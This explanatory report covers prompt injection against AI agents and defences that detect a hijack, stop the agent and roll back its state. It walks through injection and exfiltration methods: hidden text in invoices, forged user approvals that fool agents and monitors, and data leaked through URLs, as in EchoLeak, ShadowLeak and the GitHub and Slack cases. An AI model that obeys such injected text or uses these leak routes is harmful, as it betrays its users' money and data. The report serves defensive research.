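# Detecting and resetting hijacked AI agents when prompt injection cannot be fully prevented

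## Why some defenders plan for agents to be hijacked

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending email on a user's behalf. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can write text that takes control of it. Developers train models to ignore such text and build filters to catch it. By late 2026, the best models resist nearly every attempt in their developers' tests, but a few attempts still succeed. Some defenders therefore assume that an agent will sometimes be hijacked. They use a monitor that watches the agent as it runs, stops it when it appears to be following someone else's instructions, and restores it and its files to an earlier clean state.

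### The agent loop and prompt injection

A language model on its own only produces text. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), predicts the next one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. A developer turns the model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a context containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a record of everything so far. The model outputs a tool call, which is a request to fetch something or take an action outside the model. The program executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. Each round is called a step, and a long task may take hundreds of them.

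A small company might use an AI agent as an accounts assistant, with tools to read invoices from a mailbox, edit a ledger file, pay suppliers and email confirmations. The bookkeeper asks it to process the week's invoices. The agent lists the new messages in its first step and opens an invoice in its second, which adds the invoice's text (amount, due date, account number) to its context. Over the next few steps, it writes a line in the ledger, makes the payment and emails the supplier.

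Now suppose that one invoice contains an extra paragraph in pale grey type. It states that the supplier has changed banks and instructs the assistant to record the new account in the ledger, pay the balance there and send the full supplier list to an outside address for "reconciliation". The paragraph is a prompt injection, which is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Security researchers call it indirect because it arrives in content that the agent reads, so the attacker only has to send an invoice and needs no access to the agent. Once the assistant acts on the paragraph instead of the bookkeeper's request, it is a hijacked agent. The paragraph stays in the context after the step that fetched it, so it can influence every later step of the task.

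### One stream of text

Databases once had a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar fix for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains that a model has no separate channels for instructions and data, because it works by predicting the next token in a single sequence.

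Developers label the parts of that sequence with markers that show whether each passage came from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal numerical states reflect those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from those states. Because the passages were the same for every marker, the classifier could learn only from differences the markers caused.

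The researchers then ran the classifier on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. Changing the markers made little difference, because the model relied on how a passage sounds. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the markers and 85% when they wrapped the whole conversation in the user's marker, in which case the probability of "user" was only 2%.

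This matters for agents because an attacker controls how a passage sounds. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% when it measured the most. To test whether this correlation was causal, they forged passages in the style of a model's own reasoning, then reworded them to keep the argument but remove the style. The success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The experiments used models from 2025, and later training has made the crude versions of these attacks much less effective. But that training may not have fixed the underlying representation of roles, and Ye and colleagues think current defenses mostly memorize known attacks.

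### Why filters and training leave a remainder

A filter that scans incoming text for injections works best on text that looks like an injection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks con artists use on people. OpenAI's example, reported by outside researchers in 2025, is a chatty email about "restructuring materials" that mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorization to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked on ChatGPT half the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. The email contains nothing like "ignore previous instructions", so to catch it, a filter would have to recognize a lie, often without the context needed to tell that it is one.

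Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested two filters from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 4,200 pairs of business emails that were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority the user never gave, for instance that company policy had "pre-authorized" the assistant to send acknowledgments. In the other, it said only that an automated reply would be fine. The filters scored AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart. (AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The test is a little unfair to the filters, since Meta built them to catch a different kind of text and nothing in an email alone can show whether such a claim is true. But any filter of this type has that second limitation.

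Training a model to resist injections can also backfire. The same researchers compared an ordinary Llama model with SecAlign, a version fine-tuned for this purpose. When the user had asked only for a summary and the email claimed authority, the ordinary model sent an unapproved reply 54.0% of the time, while SecAlign did so 88.2% of the time.

The paper's most striking result comes from an attacker that revised its emails in response to feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails to an assistant running on the same model, trying to make it send email when its user had not authorized it to send any. In each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three independent runs of up to 15 tries, with feedback after each try. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for the unrevised emails. Most often it forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it inside a forwarded thread. The best of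 these emails also worked, unchanged, on GPT-5.4 (63.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (92.6%). Unlike many real attackers, this one had a copy of the assistant's standing instructions. Its goal was also modest, since any sent email counted as a success.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop all such attacks without blocking some legitimate requests. For example, an email might say that the finance director has approved a payment, when the accounts assistant has no way to check. The director may have approved it, or an attacker may have invented the approval. The assistant sees the same thing in both cases, so it must pay with the same probability, p. Then p is the chance that it carries out the attack if the approval is fake, and 1 − p is the chance that it wrongly holds up the payment if the approval is real. These two error rates always add up to 1, so a stricter policy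 can lower the first only by raising the second.

The proof does not show that such a pair of situations exists in a given deployment, as the paper acknowledges. A company can eliminate this particular pair by letting the assistant look up approvals in a signed register. But the paper argues that an attacker can keep inventing contexts, while each means of checking covers only some of them. That seems right for an agent with a general mailbox, but it is less obvious for an agent with one narrow job.

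David C of the NCSC advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that no product or patch will eliminate, to limit what a manipulated model can do, and to log its tool calls. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also aims to limit the impact of attacks that succeed.

### How often attacks succeed now

Only a small share of injection attacks now succeed against the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports 99.79% resistance to indirect injection, up from 96.23% for the model's predecessor. That is an average over single attacks, so about one attempt in 480 succeeds. The attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to break other models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes it as a strong attacker, used to find and fix weaknesses before wider release. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's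 approach to train Astra, so the 99.79% measures resistance to a kind of attacker that Astra was trained against.

Failure rates also vary with how an attack reaches the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in content that an agent processes.

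Success rates for single attacks understate the danger from an attacker who can try again. Anthropic and the testing firm Gray Swan measured the difference on older Claude models by counting attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers Gray Swan's results, and VentureBeat covers Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Newer models have overtaken both models.

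| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 1 | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
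| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 100 | 63% | The Decoder |

At Astra's 0.21% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts without learning between them should succeed at least once no more than 19% of the time. That figure assumes that attempts are independent (1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰), and the Opus 4.5 figures suggest that this assumption is too pessimistic. With independent attempts at 4.7%, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be above 99%, but the measured figure is 63%, presumably because some scenarios resist whatever the attacker tries. An attacker who learns between attempts could exceed 19%, as the jump from 0.67% to 96.7% in Abdelnabi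 and Bagdasarian's experiment shows.

No developer has fully prevented prompt injection. The security company PromptArmor, which has a commercial interest in the matter, reports in *FrontierBreach* that attacks succeeded against frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, during long office tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio.

Academic work on defenses relies heavily on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. An agent performs realistic tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software, where some tool results contain injections. The benchmark measures both whether the agent finishes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. Its attacks are typically explicit planted commands, which are easier to detect than the forged approvals described above.

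### Detect, stop, roll back, clean up

The strategy for attacks that get through has four parts. A monitor detects the hijacking, and the surrounding program stops the agent before its next action. The program then rolls back to a checkpoint, a copy it saved earlier of some of the state of the agent and its environment. Finally, it cleans up by removing the attacker's text, so that a restarted agent does not read the same invoice and get hijacked again. A reset consists of stopping, rolling back and cleaning up, followed by a decision to restart or abandon the task. The idea is old in computing. Since the 1980s, researchers on intrusion tolerance have designed systems that keep working correctly while an attacker controls some of their parts. In the early 2000s, David Patterson at Berkeley and Armando Fox at Stanford led a project called recovery-oriented computing, which assumed that crashes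 and operator mistakes would happen and focused on recovering quickly. Patterson and Aaron Brown built an email server whose operator could rewind it to an earlier state, repair the fault and replay the lost work. Replay is a problem for a hijacked agent because the lost work includes reading the poisoned invoice.

Evidence on how well individual safeguards protect agents is patchy. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources and collected 660 explicit pairings of attacks with safeguards such as detectors, sandboxes, memory cleanup and rollback. Researchers had directly tested the safeguard against the attack in only 278 of them.

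A forged message that fools the agent could also fool a monitor that reads the same content. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly flagged an original email as a prompt injection. But when the email was revised to include a forged quotation, the same model described the authorization as something the user had "explicitly stated". A second copy of the model checking the first could easily make the same mistake. Training a model against injections may also make it worse at reporting them. When asked to summarize emails and report suspicious ones, SecAlign flagged 54.6% of 4,300 injections written by people, while the ordinary Llama model flagged 89.8%, although neither model obeyed any of them.

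A filter has to judge the invoice on arrival, from its text alone, whereas a monitor can also use what happens after the agent reads it. Some of that evidence is in the model's internal states. Ye and colleagues could predict from these states whether an attack would succeed before the model had produced any tokens. Activation monitors are detectors that use this kind of evidence. The rest comes from what the agent then tries to do. OpenAI points out that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that turns the influence into harm. Its Safe Url mechanism looks for the action by checking whether the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it blocks the transmission or asks the user, without having to decide whether any email was honest. A monitor on the accounts assistant could likewise ignore the invoice's text and compare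 the tool calls with the bookkeeper's request. It could flag an attempt to send the supplier list to an outside address, because processing invoices never requires that.

The reply is weaker for the other half of that injection, the instruction to pay a new account. Suppliers do change banks, and the assistant's payment request looks the same whether the notice is real or forged. Here again the two situations are indistinguishable, to a monitor as well as to the agent, unless the monitor can check something outside the email, such as by calling the phone number already on file. Waiting for evidence also takes time. By the time the assistant tries to send out the supplier list, it may already have altered the ledger and paid the attacker.

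## Sorting an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

Suppose a defender detects the hijack after the accounts assistant has edited the ledger, paid the attacker and emailed out the supplier list. The defender can restore a saved copy of the ledger in seconds. The bank may be able to recall the payment, but nobody can take back the list. Defenders therefore need to know, before the agent runs, which of its actions a reset could reverse. They can start by listing every tool the agent has. An O'Reilly article on agent security recommends such an inventory, along with working out the worst outcome if each action ran when it should not. To plan for a reset, defenders also need to work out what it would take to undo each action.

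### Four classes of action

An action is restorable if a checkpoint can return everything it changed to an earlier state. Edits to files inside the agent's sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it runs, are usually restorable. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats the agent's context as always open to rollback, because the surrounding program can cut off the text after a given step.

An action is held if the agent has requested it but the program has not yet carried it out. Outward actions, such as sending an email, can wait in an outbox. An email still in the outbox has affected nobody, so a reset only has to delete it. Defenders can hold almost any outward action if the task allows for the delay.

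Some actions cannot be rolled back but can be compensated for, meaning that a new action offsets the earlier one, as a refund offsets a payment. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of an agent that rents a cloud server. Restoring the agent's files leaves the server running, so the recovery program must also send the cloud company a request to shut it down, and the bill for the time before the shutdown remains.

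Everything else is irreversible, meaning that no rollback or later action can remove the effect. *Revisable by Design* formally defines an action as reversible if it has an exact inverse that returns the world to its earlier state. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action leaves the world in an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no such further action exists or if the cost of taking it is prohibitive.

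Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 real tools in a similar way. Their scheme has no held class, but it has separate classes for tools that have no effect and tools whose effects are hard to recover from without a person or an outside process. They judged that 333 tools only read or compute things. Of the 203 that change something, they labeled 115 irreversible, 39 hard to recover from, 18 compensable and 31 restorable.

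The count of 31 "restorable" tools may be too high. Sufi later re-rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help, giving 67 a stricter class than their original label and six a looser one. The sample included all 31 "restorable" tools, but Sufi gave only two tools in total that rating. This check is weak because the AI proposed most of the new ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, but it does suggest that people sorting tools quickly will overestimate what can be undone.

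The labels that come with tools are an unreliable way to classify them. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, a developer can label a tool as read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these labels into their own classes, the results disagreed with their registry for 118 of 481 tools. The labels cannot indicate when an action can be compensated for, and they are only as trustworthy as whoever wrote them. Waghmare and Sufi treat any unfamiliar tool as irreversible until someone has examined it.

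### Ownership, observers and time

Waghmare and Sufi say that an exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state and the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. It also requires that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) sorts effects by ownership alone, calling an effect irreversible if the program running the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself. Deleting a file is therefore irreversible if the file is in a remote store that someone else controls, but not if it is on the agent's own disk. A refundable payment is also irreversible, because the refund needs the recipient's cooperation. This standard seems strict for ordinary mistakes, but it suits hijackings, in which the recipient may be the attacker.

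Later edits by other people can complicate a rollback even when the defender owns the file. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit by someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's change. Restoring the whole saved file erased the later work every time. A merge that removed only the agent's change preserved the later work if the two edits were in separate paragraphs. If both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped and a person had to decide. A ledger that several people use all day therefore becomes harder to restore as the day goes on.

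Many undo methods also expire. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks whether each tool call can be undone before allowing it. The program counts some actions as reversible only while a stated condition holds, and checks that condition against the current state each time. For example, a payment might count as reversible until the bank processes it. A defense based on detection needs actions to stay reversible long enough to detect the hijacking and complete the reset. A ten-minute undo window is too short if the monitor takes fifteen minutes to detect the hijacking.

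POLAR scores each action from 0 to 1. An action with an exact inverse gets a weight w, which reflects the rule writer's confidence in the rule. A compensable action gets w × (1 − loss), where loss includes costs such as cancellation fees, and an irreversible action gets 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring action. If the assistant edits the ledger (1), makes a payment that it can recover at a 10% loss (0.9) and emails out the supplier list (0), the sequence scores 0. An average would give 0.63, because the two recoverable actions would offset a leak that can't be undone.

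Blocking every call with a low score can keep an agent from doing its job, however. Kang and colleagues blocked any call that scored below 0.80 and measured how well six models performed simulated customer-service tasks. Four of the models did better on the airline tasks with the block, but gpt-oss-120B's task score in retail fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Much useful work involves actions that are hard to undo, so most agents will need to take some of them.

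### The output-commit problem

Designers of fault-tolerant computers ran into the same limit decades ago. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, divides crash recovery methods into those that use only checkpoints and those that also keep a log of events to replay. Both kinds can return a group of cooperating programs to an earlier, consistent state, but neither can undo an action such as printing a page. Engineers call everything that cannot roll back with the system the "outside world", and the output-commit problem is deciding when it is safe to send something there.

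The classic solution is to delay the output until the system can guarantee that it will never roll back past the state it was in when it produced the output. To do that, it might save the state or log enough events to rebuild it. Releasing the output then commits it, making its effect permanent or visible outside the system. Without the delay, the system could print a check, crash, return to an earlier state and carry on as if it had never printed the check.

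This problem is harder when an agent has been hijacked. Preserving the state that sent the message is enough after a crash, because that state was sound, but a hijacked agent's state is one the defender wants to discard, and preserving it doesn't make the message safe. Before releasing the message, the defender needs evidence that the agent was still working for its user, and that evidence may arrive several steps later or never.

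Little research on agents addresses how to undo changes. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any rollback mechanism. None reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it took.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. Two people independently labeled a sample of the works, and they agreed on 11 of the 19 that at least one of them marked as offering rollback. The total also combines restoring an agent's memory, backing out of a half-finished task, and undoing effects in the outside world, the rarest of the three. However, the researchers searched specifically for work on rollback, so they probably did not miss enough of it to change the overall finding.

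### Why disclosure is the hardest case

A checkpoint can restore a file that an attacker has deleted, but it cannot make a file secret again after the attacker has read it. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates this with a coding agent that reviews a stranger's proposed change. A comment in the code tells the agent to upload the user's private SSH key, which gives access to other computers. A checkpoint does nothing against this attack, but a sandbox can stop it by blocking either the read or the upload.

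Compensation sometimes helps. The user can cancel the stolen key and create a new one, which makes the attacker's copy useless but does not reverse anything the attacker has already done with it. A leaked supplier list or salary cannot be replaced this way. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because deleting it does not undo the disclosure.

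Disclosure is also easy to mistake for a harmless read. To fetch a web page, an agent sends the page's address to a server, and the agent can put any text in that address. An attacker can tell the agent to visit a page on the attacker's site and add a password to the end of the address. The attacker's server then records the password, even if the page doesn't exist. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit an address containing it. The researchers who devised the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated tests. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring only its own computers might not have seen it.

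### Three leaks and what a reset could have done

Researchers have demonstrated several attacks in which a single outward action was enough to leak data. The best known is EchoLeak, which targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included confidential data. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its public disclosure that June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

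Once the answer appeared on screen, a reset could not have undone the leak. A monitor would have had to inspect the answer before the software displayed it. A reset could still have removed the email, which might otherwise have caused another leak the next time Copilot retrieved it.

The GitHub leak left more time for a reset. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public code repository, and one issue contained an attacker's injection. The agent read the user's private repositories and published details from them in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could see. The details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. Between the private read and the pull request, the copied details existed only in the agent's context, and a reset would have removed them completely.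 Once the pull request was public, deleting it would only have limited the number of readers. GitHub (2025) says it has since added a scan for secrets in agents' tool calls to public repositories. The announcement describes stolen credentials, so the scan would probably miss a salary.

The Slack AI leak required a person to click a link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an attacker who posts instructions in a public channel of the workplace chat service. A colleague then asks Slack's AI for a key stored in a private channel. The AI responds with a fake error message and a link to "reauthenticate" whose address contains the key. The key doesn't leave Slack until the colleague clicks, so a reset that withdrew the answer before then would have kept the key secret. After the click, the colleague could only replace the key. Cleaning up would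 also have been difficult because the answer cited the private channel but not the attacker's message. Slack initially considered the evidence insufficient but later patched the flaw, according to OECD's *Slack AI Vulnerability Exposes Private Channel Data* (2024).

### Sorting the accounts assistant's actions

The table below sorts the accounts assistant's actions, assuming the company holds emails for ten minutes and sends queued payments to the bank at 6 p.m. These time limits are invented; real ones depend on the bank and the company's software.

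| Tool and action | Class | Undo method | Time limit | What remains after the undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox: read an invoice | Restorable | Restore the context from before the read | While the checkpoint exists | The invoice, which can hijack the next run |
| Ledger: change an account number | Restorable | Restore the saved file | Until someone uses or edits the entry | Anything colleagues did with the wrong number |
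| Payments: queue a payment | Held | Delete it from the queue | 6 p.m. | Possibly a late payment |
| Payments: overpay a real supplier | Open to compensation | Request a refund or credit | 30 days | Fees and delay |
| Payments: pay the attacker | Irreversible, unless the bank can recall it | Ask the bank to try | A few hours | The loss of any money the attacker has moved |
| Email: send a supplier a wrong confirmation | Held, then open to compensation | Delete it from the outbox, or send a correction later | 10 minutes to delete | After a correction, anything the supplier did in the meantime |
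| Email: send the supplier list to an outsider | Held, then irreversible | Delete it from the outbox | 10 minutes | Nothing if deleted in time; otherwise the outsider's copy |

The same payment tool appears in three classes, and an assistant deceived by a forged notice of new bank details may be unable to tell which one applies. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is to class the tool by its broadest effect and make exceptions only for narrowly defined calls. For example, the company could treat all immediate payments as irreversible except those that go to a supplier that has agreed to refund errors and to an account number that someone has confirmed by phone.

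The classes also don't measure the size of the harm. A large payment to an honest supplier can be compensated by a refund, but waiting a month for it could leave the company unable to pay its staff. O'Reilly's article therefore also suggests fixed limits, such as requiring a person's approval for any invoice above $10,000.

### How context changes the class

Suppose the company connects the ledger to its bank, and every evening the accounting software pays each balance due to the account number the ledger shows. The assistant's tool for editing the ledger has not changed, but an edit can now send money to an attacker. Restoring the ledger before the software runs that evening prevents the payment, but restoring it afterward corrects the file without recovering the money. Whoever sorts the assistant's actions has to find out what other programs do with the files it edits, and check again whenever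 someone connects a new program.

Posting a link in a chat can become irreversible in the same way. Willison (2024) points out that Slack and Discord automatically fetch links in messages to show a preview. If an agent posts a link with a secret in its address, the preview can send the secret to the attacker before anyone clicks. This would remove the delay before a click, which made a reset possible in the Slack AI demonstration.

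Even an approved destination can become unsafe. O'Reilly's article describes ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, in which an agent sent customer data to a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted sites. The domain's registration had expired, and researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

An action's class can change depending on what the agent has already done. Fetching a web page is fairly safe when the agent has seen nothing confidential, but after it has read the mailbox, the same request could leak a secret. Once an agent has read any data, a guard built by Waghmare and Sufi treats every tool that can send information out, including web fetches, as irreversible unless all the destinations are on an approved list. The guard asks the user before each such call.

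In recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 29 successful attacks included an identifiable action that served the attacker. The guard would have paused that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that requires approval for writes but not reads. The guard caught the other 11 because it treats web fetches as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have requested approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But both rules interrupt the user an average of about 1.6 times per harmless run, and the recordings cannot show whether a user interrupted that often would have refused the harmful requests.

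## Taking checkpoints an agent can return to

The defender can undo an edit to the ledger only if they saved the ledger before the edit. A checkpoint of the accounts assistant might contain its context, its files, its running programs, or all three. If the defender restores only the context from before the assistant opened the fraudulent invoice, the injected paragraph disappears, but the ledger still lists the attacker's account number. Restoring only the files corrects the ledger but leaves the injected paragraph in the context, so the assistant may repeat the edit at its next step.

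### Three recovery boundaries

The recovery boundary separates the state that a rollback restores from the state it leaves unchanged. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save agents' state and found that they place this boundary in three places.

Some systems save framework state, which is the conversation, intermediate results and remaining steps tracked by the program that runs the agent loop. Others save the workspace, usually a folder of project files. The broadest checkpoints cover the whole operating system or virtual machine (a simulated computer), including its disk, memory and all running programs. Even these leave out remote services, and they may leave out the conversation if the agent's framework runs on another machine.

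| System | Boundary | When it saves | How long it keeps copies | What a rollback restores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Framework | After each round of scheduled operations, once enabled | No default limit | The conversation and progress at the chosen point; later operations run again |
| CrewAI | Framework | After each completed task, by default | Optional maximum number | Progress, outputs and agents' memory |
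| Hermes | Workspace | Before file writes and commands it recognizes as destructive, once enabled | 20 per project and 500 MB in total, by default | Files, plus the latest turn of the conversation |
| Cline | Workspace | After file changes and terminal commands | No default limit | Files, task history or both |
| E2B | Virtual machine | When the developer's program requests it | Until someone deletes them | A new sandbox with the saved disk, memory and programs |

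Hermes removes only the latest turn of the conversation, so an injection that arrived earlier stays in the context. Restoring some parts of the state without others can also create security failures, such as an approval that remains after the file it applied to is gone.

In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how much recovery from a sandbox crash depends on what a checkpoint includes. They recorded agents solving tasks, crashed each run once at a random point, restored it and replayed the rest. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation led to a correct result in 13% of runs by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 8% of runs by another agent, iFlow. Restoring the files as well raised this to 28% and 42%. On SWE-bench, a set of bugs to fix in real software, restoring the conversation and files always worked. The Terminal-Bench tasks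 often depended on programs running in the background, while the bug fixes rarely did.

A crash destroys those background programs, but after a hijacking, the danger is often that a program the attacker started is still running. Restoring files does not stop it. For an assistant that only edits files and calls outside services, saving the context and files is probably enough, as long as the reset also shuts down everything running in the sandbox.

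### Copying files

The simplest way to save files is to copy all of them. Yan's fault-tolerant sandbox for coding agents copies a 250 MB project folder before any command that its rules neither block nor classify as safe. In a test that installed a software package, this increased the time from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds, but the two timings imply 39%. The sandbox restored the files in all 20 tests in which a command failed. It offers little protection against hijacking because it deletes the copy as soon as a command finishes without an error, and a successful attack usually produces no error.

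Cline and Hermes avoid storing unchanged files again by keeping checkpoints in a shadow Git repository. Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, computes a fingerprint of each file's contents and stores a new copy only if the fingerprint has changed. The shadow repository is separate from the project's own Git history, so the agent's checkpoints do not clutter the developers' record. Git still has to scan the folder for changes, which takes longer in larger projects.

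A filesystem can skip the scan because it handles every write as it happens. In a layered filesystem, the agent sees one ordinary folder, but the files sit in a stack of read-only layers with a writable layer on top. When the agent changes a file from a lower layer, the filesystem copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy, a technique called copy-on-write. To take a checkpoint, the filesystem freezes the top layer and adds an empty writable one above it. To roll back, it returns to the chosen checkpoint's layers and adds a new empty writable layer on top.

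Linux normally doesn't allow the stack of layers to change once it starts using the filesystem. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) changes this so that the layers can be switched while the agent's programs keep their files open. Switching layers during a rollback takes 0.19 milliseconds. DeltaBox also copies only the 4 KB blocks that the agent overwrites, so a small edit to a large file takes little space.

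*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents YoloFS, which leaves the real files unchanged until the user approves the agent's work. It puts changed files in a separate store and lists every change in a journal. By default, it adds a marker to the journal after each command, and each marker serves as a snapshot. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS uses the journal to find the version of each file that was current at that point.

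Old snapshots do not slow YoloFS down, because ordinary reads and writes use only the current state. Its read and write speeds were within 2% of those of a standard Linux filesystem. It handled hundreds of snapshots, while a setup based on OverlayFS, Linux's usual layered filesystem, failed at about 50. In a test based on real changes to the Linux kernel, saving more than 100,000 files permanently at the end took an extra 3.5 seconds.

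Zhong and colleagues also gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly damaged files. YoloFS showed the agent a list of changed files after each command, and the agent undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still reject the changes. A hijacked agent has no reason to report or undo the attacker's edits, so YoloFS's protection against prompt injection depends mainly on the user's review.

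### Saving running programs

Memory is harder to save than files because running programs change it constantly. CRIU, a Linux tool, pauses a program and writes its memory, its open files and its place in the code to disk. *CUSTOS* (2026), a paper on preserving evidence during an attack, reports a median time of about 65 milliseconds for a program using 256 MiB of memory. Saving memory takes much longer when many agents share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that 64 simultaneous memory dumps of 1 GB each took 47 seconds, whereas a file snapshot took no more than about 22 milliseconds even under heavy load.

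Incremental snapshots reduce the amount of data saved at each checkpoint after the first. Linux divides memory into pages and can mark each page that a program writes to. After one full dump, CRIU can save only the marked pages, clear the marks and repeat the process at the next checkpoint. A restore combines the full dump with the later changes.

DeltaBox makes incremental dumps and also keeps a frozen duplicate of the agent's program in memory at each checkpoint. The duplicate is quick to create because it shares memory pages with the running program until the program changes them. To roll back, DeltaBox starts a new copy from the duplicate and switches the file layers to match.

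Dong and colleagues tested DeltaBox on SWE-bench tasks in which the agent tried many possible fixes and returned to an earlier state about 28 times per run. Between checkpoints, an average of 12.2% of the program's memory and 0.005% of its files changed. A checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds and ran entirely while the agent was waiting for the model's next response. A rollback took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 milliseconds if DeltaBox had discarded the duplicate and had to restore from the dump on disk. On the same tasks, E2B took about 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to restore one.

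DeltaBox can cap the number of duplicates, because without a limit, memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. It also does not checkpoint files outside the task's code repository. That suits a search for bug fixes, but for security it is a more serious problem than memory use, because a hijacked agent can write elsewhere. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed, the harm reached beyond the project folder, although most of their cases involved agent mistakes rather than prompt injection.

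Crab takes fewer checkpoints by skipping steps that change nothing. It runs outside the sandbox and uses the operating system to track file changes, new programs and writes to memory. At the end of each step, it saves the files, the running programs, both or neither. It skipped up to 87% of steps. In a manual check of 2,063 steps, it had missed no change that a recovery would need.

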